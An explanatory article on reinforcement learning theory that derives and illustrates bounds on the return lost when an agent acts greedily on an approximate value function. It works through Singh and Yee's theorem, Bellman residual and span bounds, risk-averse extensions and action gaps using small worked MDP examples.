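# Acting greedily on an approximate value function: how small value errors become large losses of return

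## What does it mean to act greedily on an approximate value function?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, can learn to make a sequence of choices that earns as much reward as possible. Many of its methods rely on a value function, which gives the total reward the agent can still expect to collect from each situation it can be in. An agent with a value function can choose an action by looking one step ahead. For each available action, it adds the immediate reward to the value of the next situation, and it takes the action with the highest sum. Computer scientists call this procedure greedy because it compares only the immediate options.

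Acting greedily on an exactly correct value function is also optimal in the long run. Outside small problems, however, the agent has only an estimate, and it is not obvious how close to optimal greedy choice remains when that estimate is slightly wrong.

### States, rewards and return

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. It receives a reward r(s,a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still affects the future. Sutton and Barto (2018) illustrate the model in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning* with a robot that collects empty soda cans. Its state is its battery level, high or low. It can search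 for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, on a low battery, go home to recharge. Each can gives a reward of 1, and a flat battery, which forces a rescue, gives a reward of −3. Searching brings in more cans than waiting but drains the battery, so the action with the higher immediate reward may leave the robot in a worse state.

The agent's aim is therefore the return, the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay:

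r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A constant reward of 1 per step gives a return of 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. This number is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards carry significant weight. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.9, the first ten steps hold about 65 percent of the total weight and all later steps hold the other 35 percent.

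A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its value in state s, V^π(s), is the expected return from following π from s. The optimal value V*(s) is the highest value that any policy can reach from s, and Q*(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove in their draft textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that a single policy can attain V* from every state, using only the current state to choose each action and never randomising.

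### Why one step of lookahead is enough when the values are exact

The optimal value of a state equals the reward for the best action there plus the discounted optimal value of wherever that action leads. The Bellman operator T turns this relation into a procedure. It takes any value function V and replaces each state's value by the best one-step score:

(TV)(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

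where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In this notation V* = TV*, so V* is a fixed point of the operator. The greedy policy for V takes, in each state, the action that attains the maximum. Several actions may tie, in which case V has several greedy policies, and the theory lets the agent break ties however it likes.

Acting greedily on V* is optimal, as repeated substitution shows. Because the greedy action attains the maximum, V*(s₀) equals the expected first reward plus γ times the expected value of V*(s₁). The same equation holds at every later state, so after n substitutions V*(s₀) equals the greedy policy's expected discounted rewards over n steps, plus γⁿ times the expected optimal value of the state it has reached. If rewards are bounded, that last term goes to zero as n grows, so V*(s₀) equals the greedy policy's expected return.

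In a navigation task from Agarwal and colleagues, an agent on a grid gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square and nothing before that. The value of a square d steps from the goal is γ^d, so at γ = 0.9 a square five steps away has value 0.59 and a square four steps away has value 0.66. The neighbour with the highest value is always one step closer to the goal, so an agent that always moves there follows a shortest path without searching for one. Sutton and Barto make the general point that V* already accounts for the rewards of all later behaviour, so a local comparison is enough.

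The operator T has a second property that matters for everything that follows. Measure the distance between two value functions U and V by their largest disagreement in any single state, written ‖U−V‖∞ and called the maximum norm. Applying T to both functions shrinks this distance by at least the factor γ:

‖TU − TV‖∞ ≤ γ ‖U − V‖∞

To see why, let a be the best action under U in any state s. Then (TU)(s) is the one-step score of a under U, while (TV)(s) is at least the one-step score of a under V. Both scores include the same reward r(s,a), which cancels when we subtract. So (TU)(s) − (TV)(s) is at most γ times an average of the differences U(s′) − V(s′), and an average cannot exceed the largest of them. Swapping U and V gives the same bound in the other direction. This property makes T a contraction, which has only one fixed point, so V* is the only function with V = TV. Value iteration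 computes V* by starting from any values and applying T repeatedly, which shrinks the error to at most γ times its previous size each round.

### Why agents work with estimates

Value iteration, like the other classical planning methods, requires complete knowledge of the rewards and transition probabilities (*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). It also requires a table with one entry per state and a pass over the whole table in every round. The rules of backgammon give the rewards and transition probabilities, but the game has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated in 2018 that the fastest computers would take thousands of years to solve for V*. A problem described by only ten quantities, each with a hundred possible levels, has just as many states. This growth in the number of states is called the curse of dimensionality, and *A Survey of Reinforcement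 Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes how it limits exact methods to problems that are small or can be made small.

The agent can instead replace the table with a formula, such as a neural network, that has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are states. It then tunes the parameters to fit the rewards it observes. This makes large problems manageable, but the values become approximate. Changing one parameter changes the values of many states, so correcting the value of one state can introduce an error in another. The formula may also be unable to represent the true V*, whatever its parameters.

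For a while, there was little theory about how such errors affect behaviour. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, observed that convergence results at the time commonly assumed lookup tables, and asked whether small approximation errors could produce arbitrarily bad performance. Some experiments with approximation had succeeded, including Tesauro's work on backgammon, but there were also informal reports that it was hard to get working.

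### A three-state example

The effect of a small error is easiest to follow in a simple MDP. This one has three states, A, B and C, with γ = 0.9. In each state the agent can stay or move. Staying gives a reward of 1 in A, 1.2 in B and 0 in C. Moving gives a reward of 0 and leads from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. All transitions and rewards are deterministic.

No state gives a reward of more than 1.2 per step, so no policy can beat staying in B forever, which returns 1.2 × 10 = 12. Therefore V*(B) = 12. From A, moving to B gives 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. Staying in A for one more step and acting optimally afterwards gives slightly less, 1 + 0.9 × 10.8 = 10.72. So the right action in A is to move, and V*(A) = 10.8. From C, the best action is to move to A, so V*(C) = 0.9 × 10.8 = 9.72. These three values are V* because they satisfy V = TV, which has only one solution.

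Now suppose the agent has an estimate V̂ that is 0.05 too high in A, 0.05 too low in B and exactly right in C. The value error ε, the largest difference between V̂ and V* over all states, is 0.05, less than half a percent of the true value in either A or B. The greedy policy π̂ chooses the action with the highest one-step score under V̂. In A, staying scores 1 + 0.9 × 10.85 = 10.765 and moving scores 0.9 × 11.95 = 10.755, so π̂ stays by a margin of 0.01. It still chooses the right actions in the other two states, staying in B and moving in C.

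Under this policy, an agent in A stays there forever and collects 1 per step, for a return of 10. An agent in B still gets 12. An agent in C moves to A and gets stuck there, for a return of 9.

| State | V* | V̂ | Greedy action | Value earned | Policy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.80 | 10.85 | stay | 10.00 | 0.80 |
| B | 12.00 | 11.95 | stay | 12.00 | 0.00 |
| C | 9.72 | 9.72 | move | 9.00 | 0.72 |

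The final column is V* minus the greedy policy's true value. Singh and Yee call this difference the loss, and the lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* call it the policy loss. Here an error of 0.05 produces a loss of 0.8, which is sixteen times as large. A single wrong choice in A, staying for one step and then moving, reduces the return by only 10.8 − 10.72 = 0.08. But staying returns the agent to A, where it makes the same choice again, and a loss of 0.08 at every step adds up to 0.8 over the effective horizon of 10. Singh and Yee's theorem bounds the loss at 2γε/(1−γ), which is 0.9 here.

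V̂ is a set of numbers, the greedy policy is a set of actions, and the value of that policy is a second set of numbers, which the agent has not computed and may never learn. In A the estimate is 10.85 but the policy earns only 10, even though V̂ lies within 0.05 of the optimum. Singh and Yee point out that V̂ equals the value of its greedy policy only when V̂ = V*. If the two were equal, backing up V̂ by one step under that policy would reproduce V̂. Because the policy is greedy, that step is an application of T, so V̂ would be a fixed point of T, and V* is the only one.

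The errors and the losses do not occur in the same states. The return from B is still optimal even though its estimated value is wrong. From C, the policy loses 0.72 because the path runs through A, although C's estimated value is exact and the action chosen there is correct. The loss also does not grow smoothly with the error. The true value of B exceeds that of A by 1.2, and the greedy policy remains optimal until the estimated difference, V̂(B) − V̂(A), drops to 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Below that threshold the policy stays in A, and the return from A falls directly from 10.8 to 10.

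Even a large error can be harmless. After eight rounds, value iteration starting from all zeros gives values of about 5.70 for A, 6.83 for B and 4.70 for C. All three are more than 5 too low, a hundred times the error of V̂, but the greedy policy for them is optimal. The estimates are too low by nearly the same amount, so the comparison between actions is still correct.

### Acting on V̂ and acting on Q̂

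To compare staying with moving, the agent in the example had to know each action's reward and where it leads. Acting greedily on V̂ always requires the rewards and the transition probabilities needed to average the next state's value. In a board game, the rules provide both. A robot on unfamiliar ground would have to learn a model of its surroundings before it could use V̂, or else try each action in a simulator and average the results.

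With an estimate Q̂ of the action values, an agent can act greedily without knowing the rewards or which states follow. It looks up Q̂(s,a) for each action in its current state and takes the action with the highest value. Sutton and Barto describe the action-value function as a cache of all the one-step searches that an agent with V* would have to carry out. The function to learn is larger, because it has a value for every pair of state and action. In the example, that means six numbers, where V* has three. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates these numbers from experience, and it suits problems in which the agent can observe transitions but nobody can write down their probabilities.

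An error in V̂ affects the decision less than an equal error in an estimate of Q*, because the agent shrinks the error when it multiplies the next state's value by γ. In state A, Q* is 10.72 for staying and 10.8 for moving, so errors of just over 0.04 in opposite directions in the estimate of Q* reverse the choice. With V̂, the same reversal takes errors of more than 0.044.

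## How much return can a value error cost?

Singh and Yee's bound on the policy loss, which was 0.9 in the three-state example, holds for every MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. If V̂ lies within ε of V* in every state, and π̂ is a greedy policy for V̂, then in every state s

V*(s) − V^π̂(s) ≤ 2γε/(1−γ)

The limit on the loss doesn't depend on the number of states, how the agent arrived at V̂, or how it breaks ties. For a fixed γ, the limit is proportional to ε, so a small enough error guarantees a small loss.

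Bertsekas had already published a similar guarantee in his 1987 book *Dynamic Programming*. Andrew Barto pointed this out to Singh and Yee, who presented their note partly as a way to bring the older result to machine learning researchers. Bertsekas's bound is 2ε/(1−γ), and theirs is γ times that. The difference is only 1 percent at γ = 0.99, but it grows as γ falls. As γ approaches 0, Singh and Yee's bound also goes to 0, as it should, because an agent that cares only about the immediate reward makes no use of V̂.

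### The proof

Let L(s) = V*(s) − V^π̂(s) be the policy loss in state s. There are finitely many states, so the loss reaches its maximum in some state z. Let a be an optimal action in z, and let b be the action that π̂ takes there.

**Step 1.** The greedy policy chose b, so b must score at least as high as a under V̂:

r(z,a) + γ Σ P(y|z,a) V̂(y) ≤ r(z,b) + γ Σ P(y|z,b) V̂(y)

where the sums run over the possible next states y.

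**Step 2.** Each V̂(y) is at least V*(y) − ε and at most V*(y) + ε. Putting the lower limit on the left and the upper limit on the right keeps the inequality true. The probabilities add up to 1, so ε contributes exactly γε on each side:

r(z,a) + γ Σ P(y|z,a) V*(y) − γε ≤ r(z,b) + γ Σ P(y|z,b) V*(y) + γε

Apart from the γε terms, the left side is Q*(z,a) and the right side is Q*(z,b). Therefore

Q*(z,a) − Q*(z,b) ≤ 2γε

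This difference is the cost of taking b once and acting optimally from then on.

**Step 3.** The agent does not act optimally from then on, because it keeps following π̂. Its true value in z is r(z,b) + γ Σ P(y|z,b) V^π̂(y), while V*(z) = Q*(z,a). Subtracting one from the other, and adding and subtracting Q*(z,b), splits the loss into two parts:

L(z) = [Q*(z,a) − Q*(z,b)] + γ Σ P(y|z,b) L(y)

The bracket is the cost of the choice in z. The sum is the discounted loss that the agent still has ahead of it.

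**Step 4.** No state has a larger loss than z, so the average of L(y) over the next states is at most L(z). Together with step 2 this gives

L(z) ≤ 2γε + γL(z)

Subtracting γL(z) from both sides and dividing by 1−γ gives L(z) ≤ 2γε/(1−γ). No state has a larger loss than z, so the same bound holds for every state.

The 2 in the bound appears because V̂ can underestimate the states that the best action leads to by ε and overestimate the states that the chosen action leads to by ε. The γ appears because the agent knows the immediate rewards exactly, so the only errors are in the next state's value, which is discounted by one step. The factor 1/(1−γ) appears because the agent may lose the same amount again at every later step.

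All three causes are present in state A of the example. The two errors of 0.05 shift the comparison between moving and staying by 2 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.09. This is slightly more than the true difference of 0.08, so the agent chooses the wrong action, and it repeats the mistake at every step. If the true difference had been 0.09, the loss would have been 0.9 instead of 0.8.

### Loss per step and loss of return

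The equation in step 3 holds in any state, so it also applies to each L(y) on its own right-hand side. Substituting repeatedly turns the policy loss into a sum over time. At each step the agent pays the difference in Q* between the best action and the one it takes, and γ discounts that cost once for every step of delay. Step 2 limits each cost to 2γε, so the total is at most

2γε (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γε/(1−γ)

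Singh and Yee interpret their result to mean that a greedy policy does no worse than one that loses about twice the approximation error at each step. A single decision therefore never loses much more than the error in the values, but the total loss of return is larger because it adds up over many decisions.

| γ | Effective horizon | Largest loss with V̂, 2γε/(1−γ) | Largest loss with Q̂, 2ε/(1−γ) |
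|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 18ε | 20ε |
| 0.99 | 100 | 198ε | 200ε |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,998ε | 2,000ε |

Whether a factor of 198 is alarming depends on what ε is compared with. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so no policy can lose more than 1/(1−γ). The theorem gives a tighter limit than this only if 2γε is less than 1, so ε must be smaller than about half the largest reward for a single step.

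At γ = 0.99 returns go up to 100, so an estimate within 1 of V* everywhere is accurate to 1 percent of the range. But the bound on its loss is 198, almost twice the highest possible return, so the theorem guarantees nothing. At γ = 0.999, any guarantee requires accuracy to about 0.05 percent of the range. An error of 0.01 lowers the return by at most about 0.02 per step at any discount factor, but a longer horizon makes the values larger, so the same absolute accuracy is harder to achieve.

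### Errors in Q̂, in the rewards and over a fixed number of steps

Suppose an agent acts greedily on Q̂, which is within ε of Q* for every state and action. If it chooses b over a in state z, then Q*(z,a) − ε ≤ Q*(z,b) + ε, so Q*(z,b) is at most 2ε below Q*(z,a). The rest of the proof is unchanged, and the bound becomes 2ε/(1−γ). The numerator has no γ because the agent compares the Q̂ values without discounting them first.

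The theorem assumes that the agent knows the rewards. If the agent instead chooses actions using reward estimates that are wrong by up to α, the scores of a and b can each be off by a further α. Singh and Yee show that the loss is then at most

(2γε + 2α)/(1−γ)

An error in the rewards is not multiplied by γ because the agent collects the reward immediately. In the three-state example, reward errors alone can cause the same loss as errors in V̂. Suppose the agent has the exact V* but estimates the reward for staying in A as 1.05 instead of 1, and the reward for moving as −0.05 instead of 0. Staying scores 10.77 and moving scores 10.75, so the agent stays and again loses 0.8. The same formula covers wrong transition probabilities if α bounds the combined error that the rewards and probabilities introduce into any action's score.

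Some tasks end after a fixed number of steps, H, and need no discounting. The best action can then depend on how much time is left, so the agent needs a separate Q̂ for each number of remaining steps. Let L_h be the largest loss with h steps remaining. One choice costs at most 2ε and leaves h−1 steps, which gives

L_h ≤ 2ε + L_{h−1}, with L₀ = 0

and therefore L_H ≤ 2Hε. For a task of 100 steps that is 200ε, the same as the Q̂ bound at γ = 0.99, whose effective horizon is also 100. An agent that uses V̂ does slightly better, with a bound of 2(H−1)ε, because its last action ends the task and the value of having finished is exactly zero.

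### Agents that avoid risk

All of these bounds concern the expected return. A cautious agent might prefer a sure 4 to an even chance of 0 or 10, although the gamble is worth 5 on average. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, study agents that replace the expected value of the next state X with the entropic risk measure

ρ(X) = −(1/β) log E[e^(−βX)]

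where a positive β makes the agent averse to risk. With β = 0.1 the gamble is worth about 3.8. The agent applies ρ at every step, so there is still a Bellman equation and still a greedy policy. Mortensen and Talebi prove that the greedy policy's loss, measured in these risk-adjusted values, is again at most 2γε/(1−γ).

In *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026), the same two researchers extend the bound to a larger family of risk measures. The family includes the mean minus half the variance and conditional value-at-risk, which averages over only the worst outcomes.

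The bound carries over because the proof uses only two properties of the expectation. Raising some outcomes never lowers the expectation, and adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the expectation. These properties let us take ε out of the sums in step 2. They also justify step 4, because V* exceeds V^π̂ by at most L(z) in any next state, so the two risk-adjusted values differ by at most L(z).

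The minimum over next states also has both properties, so the proof covers an agent that always assumes the worst next state will occur. *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* (Heger, 1996) had already extended the analysis of policy loss to such worst-case problems.

The factor is the same, but it can greatly increase the number of samples needed for learning. In the entropic setting, Mortensen and Talebi analyse an agent that estimates the transition probabilities from a simulator. Their guarantee on the values requires a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². To limit the greedy policy's loss to a given amount, the value error must be smaller than that amount by a factor of 2γ/(1−γ). This multiplies the number of samples by the square of the factor, or about 39,000 at γ = 0.99. They can avoid this increase by bounding the error for every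 policy at once, but the number of samples then grows with the number of states.

For the ordinary expected return, the best sample bounds for learning accurate values and for learning a good policy both grow as 1/(1−γ)³, so the policy bound has no extra factor of 1/(1−γ). When the errors come from random sampling, a closer analysis can therefore give a much better guarantee than a theorem that must hold for any pattern of errors. Mortensen and Talebi explain that the techniques behind the better bounds depend on the return being a plain sum of rewards, so they do not carry over to risk-averse agents.

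### A bound that the agent can compute

Williams and Baird pointed out that an agent cannot calculate 2γε/(1−γ) in practice, because finding ε requires V*. It can calculate the Bellman residual δ, the largest absolute difference between V̂ and TV̂, by applying the operator T once. Value iteration needs no extra application of T to find the residual, which is the largest change in any value from one round to the next.

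The residual limits the value error. Going from V* to V̂ by way of TV̂, and using V* = TV* and the contraction property,

‖V* − V̂‖∞ ≤ ‖TV* − TV̂‖∞ + ‖TV̂ − V̂‖∞ ≤ γ‖V* − V̂‖∞ + δ

Solving for the value error gives ε ≤ δ/(1−γ), a result Singh and Yee credit to Porteus (1971). Substituting this into their theorem gives a computable bound on the loss of 2γδ/(1−γ)². The bound is correct, but it squares the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), so at γ = 0.99 it equals 19,800δ.

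A direct argument removes one of the two horizons. Let T_π̂ be the operator that scores the action π̂ takes in each state, whereas T scores the best action. Both operators shrink the distance between any two value functions to at most γ times its original size. The fixed point of T_π̂ is V^π̂, the true value of the greedy policy. Because π̂ is greedy for V̂, we have T_π̂V̂ = TV̂.

Now compare both V* and V^π̂ with TV̂. For the optimal values,

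‖V* − TV̂‖∞ = ‖TV* − TV̂‖∞ ≤ γ‖V* − V̂‖∞ ≤ γδ/(1−γ)

For the greedy policy, repeating the derivation of Porteus's inequality with T_π̂ in place of T shows that V̂ is within δ/(1−γ) of V^π̂. Then

‖TV̂ − V^π̂‖∞ = ‖T_π̂V̂ − T_π̂V^π̂‖∞ ≤ γ‖V̂ − V^π̂‖∞ ≤ γδ/(1−γ)

The policy loss is at most the sum of these two distances:

V*(s) − V^π̂(s) ≤ 2γδ/(1−γ)

For an agent with Q̂, the same reasoning gives a bound of 2δ/(1−γ), where δ is now the largest residual over all states and actions. Singh and Yee cite a 1993 technical report by Williams and Baird for bounds of this type that improve on the substitution. Williams and Baird (1994) returned to the subject in *Tight Performance Bounds on Greedy Policies Based on Imperfect Value Functions*.

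Two estimates for the three-state example show how the bounds compare. One is the V̂ with errors of 0.05 in opposite directions. The other comes from eight rounds of value iteration starting from zero. It is much less accurate, but its greedy policy is optimal.

| | V̂ with errors of ±0.05 | Value iteration, eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Value error ε | 0.05 | 5.17 |
| Bellman residual δ | 0.085 | 0.517 |
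| Bound from ε, 2γε/(1−γ) | 0.90 | 93.0 |
| Bound from δ, 2γδ/(1−γ) | 1.53 | 9.3 |
| Bound by substitution, 2γδ/(1−γ)² | 15.3 | 93.0 |
| Largest actual loss | 0.80 | 0 |

After eight rounds, ε is exactly ten times δ, the most that Porteus's inequality allows at γ = 0.9. This happens because all the values are too low by similar amounts. When T computes a new value for a state, the next state's value is also too low, so the old and new values differ much less from each other than either does from the true value.

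The errors in V̂ mislead the greedy policy because they have opposite signs, and in this case the residual is larger than the value error. The substitution assumes the worst case for both inequalities at once, namely that a large value error produces only a small residual and that the whole error works against the right action. The direct bound shows that these two worst cases cannot fully occur together. Algorithms that repeatedly build new estimates on old ones can still incur losses with a factor of 1/(1−γ)², as a later section explains.

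An agent that doesn't know ε can use δ instead without loosening the bound much. The residual δ is at most (1+γ)ε, so the bound from δ is always less than twice the bound from ε, and it can be far below the bound from ε.

The direct bound also gives a stopping rule for value iteration. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 in the example, δ has to fall to about 0.0056, which takes 52 rounds starting from zero. The substituted bound would require 73 rounds. Both counts are higher than necessary, because the greedy policy is already optimal after eight rounds.

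Similar bounds hold for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Yu (2026), in *CC-AOS*, considers programs that classify a signal as it arrives and decide after each reading whether to take another at a further cost. Yu proves that, without discounting, the value error is at most the full sum of the residuals over the remaining stages. The greedy policy's loss is at most twice the sum of the errors that each stage introduces into the estimated cost of continuing.

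Yu also measured residuals on recordings of engine noise, which allows a rough check of the bound. The average residual ranged from 0.0026 to 0.011 across settings. Doubling the smallest of these and adding it up over the 44 decisions in a signal of 45 readings gives 0.23. The learned policy's entire cost on signals of that length was between 0.09 and 0.15, so a bound of 0.23 would be too loose to be useful. The comparison is not exact, because the theorem uses the largest error at each stage and the measured residuals include sampling noise. Still, a policy can work well in practice even when the bound is too weak to guarantee it.

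### A small residual on limited data

The residual bound uses the largest residual over all states. An agent that learns from experience can usually check the residual only on the transitions in its data, and a small residual there guarantees much less. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) examined this problem in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* for policy evaluation, in which the agent estimates the value of a fixed policy. Their residual, the Bellman error, is therefore defined with T_π, which uses that policy's actions.

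Even with complete data, comparing Bellman errors is a poor way to decide which of two value estimates is more accurate. If an estimate is too high by 1 everywhere, its Bellman error is only 1−γ, or 0.01 at γ = 0.99, because the errors on the two sides of the Bellman equation nearly cancel. If instead the errors are +1 or −1 at random, the average absolute Bellman error is 1. The value errors are the same size in both cases, but the Bellman errors differ by a factor of 100. Conversely, if the largest Bellman error is 1 at γ = 0.99, the largest value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

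Missing data cause a more serious failure. Fujimoto and colleagues show that the value error of a state and action is 1/(1−γ) times the average residual over the state-action pairs the policy goes on to visit. If some of those pairs are missing from the data, their contribution to the error can be arbitrarily large. Their example has two states, s₀ and s₁, and every reward is zero, so all true values are zero. The data contain one transition, from s₀ to s₁. Estimates of C for s₀ and C/γ for s₁ satisfy the Bellman equation on this transition exactly for any C. The residual on the data is therefore zero, but the value of s₀ is wrong by C. The estimates violate the Bellman equation only at s₁, and the data contain no transition from that state.

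The same thing happened in standard benchmark tasks. Fujimoto and colleagues compared a method that minimises the Bellman error directly with fitted Q-evaluation, which repeatedly fits the estimate to targets computed from an earlier version of itself. Direct minimisation achieved a lower Bellman error but a higher value error. This happened even when the data came from the policy under evaluation, and the mismatch was worse with data from other policies. Rawat's 2026 survey includes a section on zero Bellman error with large value error.

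Suppose the agent in the two-state example has a second action in s₀ that gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. If that transition is added to the data and Q̂ has the correct value of 1 for it, the residual is still zero on all the data. But if C is greater than 1, the greedy policy moves to s₁ instead and gets a return of 0.

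## When is the worst case reached, and when is the loss far smaller?

In the three-state example, the bound 2γε/(1−γ) was nearly exact for the V̂ with errors of 0.05 but too loose to be useful for the V̂ from eight rounds of value iteration. How tight the bound is depends on the pattern of the errors and on how close the actions are in value.

### Two states that reach the bound

An MDP with two states, A and B, reaches the bound exactly. B is absorbing, so an agent there stays forever and earns 0 at every step. In A the agent can move to B for a reward of 0, or stay in A for a reward of −2γε. Moving is better, so V* is 0 in both states.

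Now let V̂(A) = ε and V̂(B) = −ε, so that both values are wrong by exactly ε. The one-step scores in A are

stay: −2γε + γε = −γε

move: 0 − γε = −γε

The actions tie under the approximate value function, so a greedy policy may stay. If it does, it stays forever and receives a reward of −2γε at every step, for a return of −2γε/(1−γ). The optimal return is 0, so the policy loss is 2γε/(1−γ), which equals Singh and Yee's bound. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the reward for staying is −0.09 per step and the loss is 0.9.

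The bound for Q̂ is exact for the same reason. If staying costs 2ε, then Q* in A is 0 for moving and −2ε for staying. An estimate of −ε for both actions is within ε of both true values, and the agent may again stay forever, losing 2ε/(1−γ). A guarantee that covers every MDP cannot have a smaller constant than the V̂ bound, though that bound may be loose for most problems. The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* describe it as quite likely loose.

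The loss is this large only if the errors in the two states that the agent compares have opposite signs and are both of size ε. If V̂ were too high by ε in both A and B, moving would have the higher estimated value, by 2γε.

To reach the worst case, the penalty for staying must also equal 2γε, the largest penalty at which the errors can still make the agent stay. If the penalty were larger, the agent would move and lose nothing. If it were only a tenth of 2γε, the agent would stay, but the loss would be a tenth of the bound.

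The worst case also requires the agent to face the same kind of choice repeatedly. Suppose that staying leads back to A only with probability p and otherwise takes the agent to B. The value errors can then mask a penalty of at most 2pγε, which the agent incurs again only if it is still in A. The loss becomes 2pγε/(1−γp). At γ = 0.99, that is 198ε when p = 1, but about 16ε when p = 0.9, which is more than 90% smaller, and about 2ε when p = 0.5. A long series of different states can cause the same loss as repeated returns to A if each state presents a similar choice.

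Finally, the loss reaches the bound only if the agent breaks the tie the wrong way. Any increase in the penalty removes both the tie and the loss. But a tiny decrease makes the agent strictly prefer staying, and the loss is then only slightly below the bound. So a better tie-breaking rule would keep the loss from reaching the bound exactly, but it would not allow a meaningfully lower bound.

### Errors that cancel out

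Adding the same constant c to every value of V̂ adds γc to every one-step score, so the greedy policy does not change. An estimate that is 1,000 too high in every state is therefore as good as V* for choosing actions, and acting on it loses no return. Its value error ε is still 1,000, so a large ε does not always mean a large loss.

The span leaves the shift out. The span of a function is its largest value minus its smallest, and Scherrer (2007), in *Performance Bounds for λ Policy Iteration*, notes that it equals twice the smallest maximum norm that a constant shift can achieve. Shift V̂ so that its largest overestimate and its largest underestimate are equal. Its value error is now half the span of V* − V̂, and its greedy policy is the same as before. Singh and Yee's theorem then gives

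V*(s) − V^π̂(s) ≤ γ · span(V* − V̂)/(1−γ)

The span is never more than 2ε, so this bound is never weaker than 2γε/(1−γ). *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer, 2018) proves that the bound is exact, using a family of MDPs whose smallest member has two states. In the state where the agent chooses, staying gives a reward of −γΔ and moving gives a reward of 0. The estimate is 0 in that state and −Δ in the other. This is the two-state example above with Δ = 2ε and every value of V̂ lowered by ε. The larger members are chains of states on which algorithms that repeatedly re-estimate values fail, as a later section discusses.

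The same shift improves the bound that the agent can compute. Adding c to V̂ changes TV̂ − V̂ by −(1−γ)c in every state, so a suitable c reduces the Bellman residual to half the span of TV̂ − V̂, and the bound on the loss becomes γ · span(TV̂ − V̂)/(1−γ). The numbers for the two estimates in the three-state example are as follows.

| | V̂ with errors of ±0.05 | Value iteration, eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
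| Bound from ε | 0.90 | 93.0 |
| Span of V* − V̂ | 0.10 | 0.141 |
| Bound from that span | 0.90 | 1.27 |
| Bound from δ | 1.53 | 9.3 |
| Span of TV̂ − V̂ | 0.13 | 0.086 |
| Bound from that span | 1.17 | 0.77 |
| Largest actual loss | 0.80 | 0 |

The errors of ±0.05 are centred on zero, so using their span gives no tighter bound than using ε. After eight rounds of value iteration, nearly all of the error is a shift shared by every state, so using the span instead of ε lowers the bound from 93 to 1.27.

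Using the span of the residual also lets value iteration stop sooner. A stopping rule based on the largest residual took 52 rounds to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1. After ten rounds, one more application of T raises all three values by exactly the same amount, so the span of the residual is zero. This guarantees that the greedy policy is optimal, although every value is still more than 4 too low.

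An agent that acts greedily on Q̂ only compares actions within one state, so Q̂ can be wrong by a different constant in each state without affecting any choice. If the error varies by at most v between the actions of any single state, the loss is at most v/(1−γ).

This argument is weaker for tasks that end, because the agent often knows that the value after the end is exactly zero. If V̂ is too high by c in every unfinished state, the error is c before the end and 0 after it, so the span is c. The agent may then put off finishing, and the waiting example in the next section shows how long the delay can be.

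### The error at which the bound becomes empty

As the previous section showed, the bound is uninformative once it reaches the largest possible loss for any policy. This happens at ε = R/(2γ), where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. At γ = 0.99, that error is only about 0.5 percent of the range of possible returns.

The two-state example shows that the accuracy requirement has to be this strict. When ε = R/(2γ), staying earns −R, the lowest reward in the MDP, and the greedy policy may stay forever. At γ = 0.99, an estimate within about half a percent of the value range everywhere can therefore produce the worst possible policy. Any stronger guarantee at this level of accuracy has to assume something about the MDP or the errors.

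The span version of the bound also becomes vacuous once the span of V* − V̂ reaches R/γ. A constant error shared by all states, however large, does not affect the span.

### Action gaps

In practice, greedy policies often do well with value estimates far less accurate than the worst case would require. Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, set out to explain why. His example is the mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to build momentum to climb a hill. An agent can solve it in the optimal number of steps every time while its action values are still far from Q*.

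His explanation starts from the action gap, the difference in Q* between the best action in a state and the best non-optimal action. Step 2 of the proof in the previous section shows that the greedy action is never worse than the best one by more than 2γε. If the gap in a state is larger than 2γε, every non-optimal action is worse by more than that, so the greedy policy must choose an optimal action there. For an agent that acts greedily on Q̂, the threshold is 2ε. If the gap exceeds the threshold in every state, the agent acts optimally, and a more accurate value function would not improve its return.

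In the three-state example, the action gaps are 0.08 in A, 3.25 in B and 0.97 in C. These gaps determine which choices an error of a given size can make wrong, and the most return the agent can lose as a result.

| Value error ε | Largest gap the errors can hide, 2γε | Choices that can be wrong | Largest possible loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.072 | none | 0 | 0.72 |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | A | 0.80 | 0.90 |
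| 0.20 | 0.36 | A | 0.80 | 3.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | A | 0.80 | 9.00 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | A, C | 9.72 | 9.90 |

The bound grows linearly with the error, but the worst loss in this MDP rises in steps. It stays at 0.8 while the error grows more than tenfold, from just above 0.044 to 0.54. The bound is exact at both thresholds because the wrong choice in A or C leads straight back to the same state. Between them, the bound overestimates the worst loss by more and more as the error grows.

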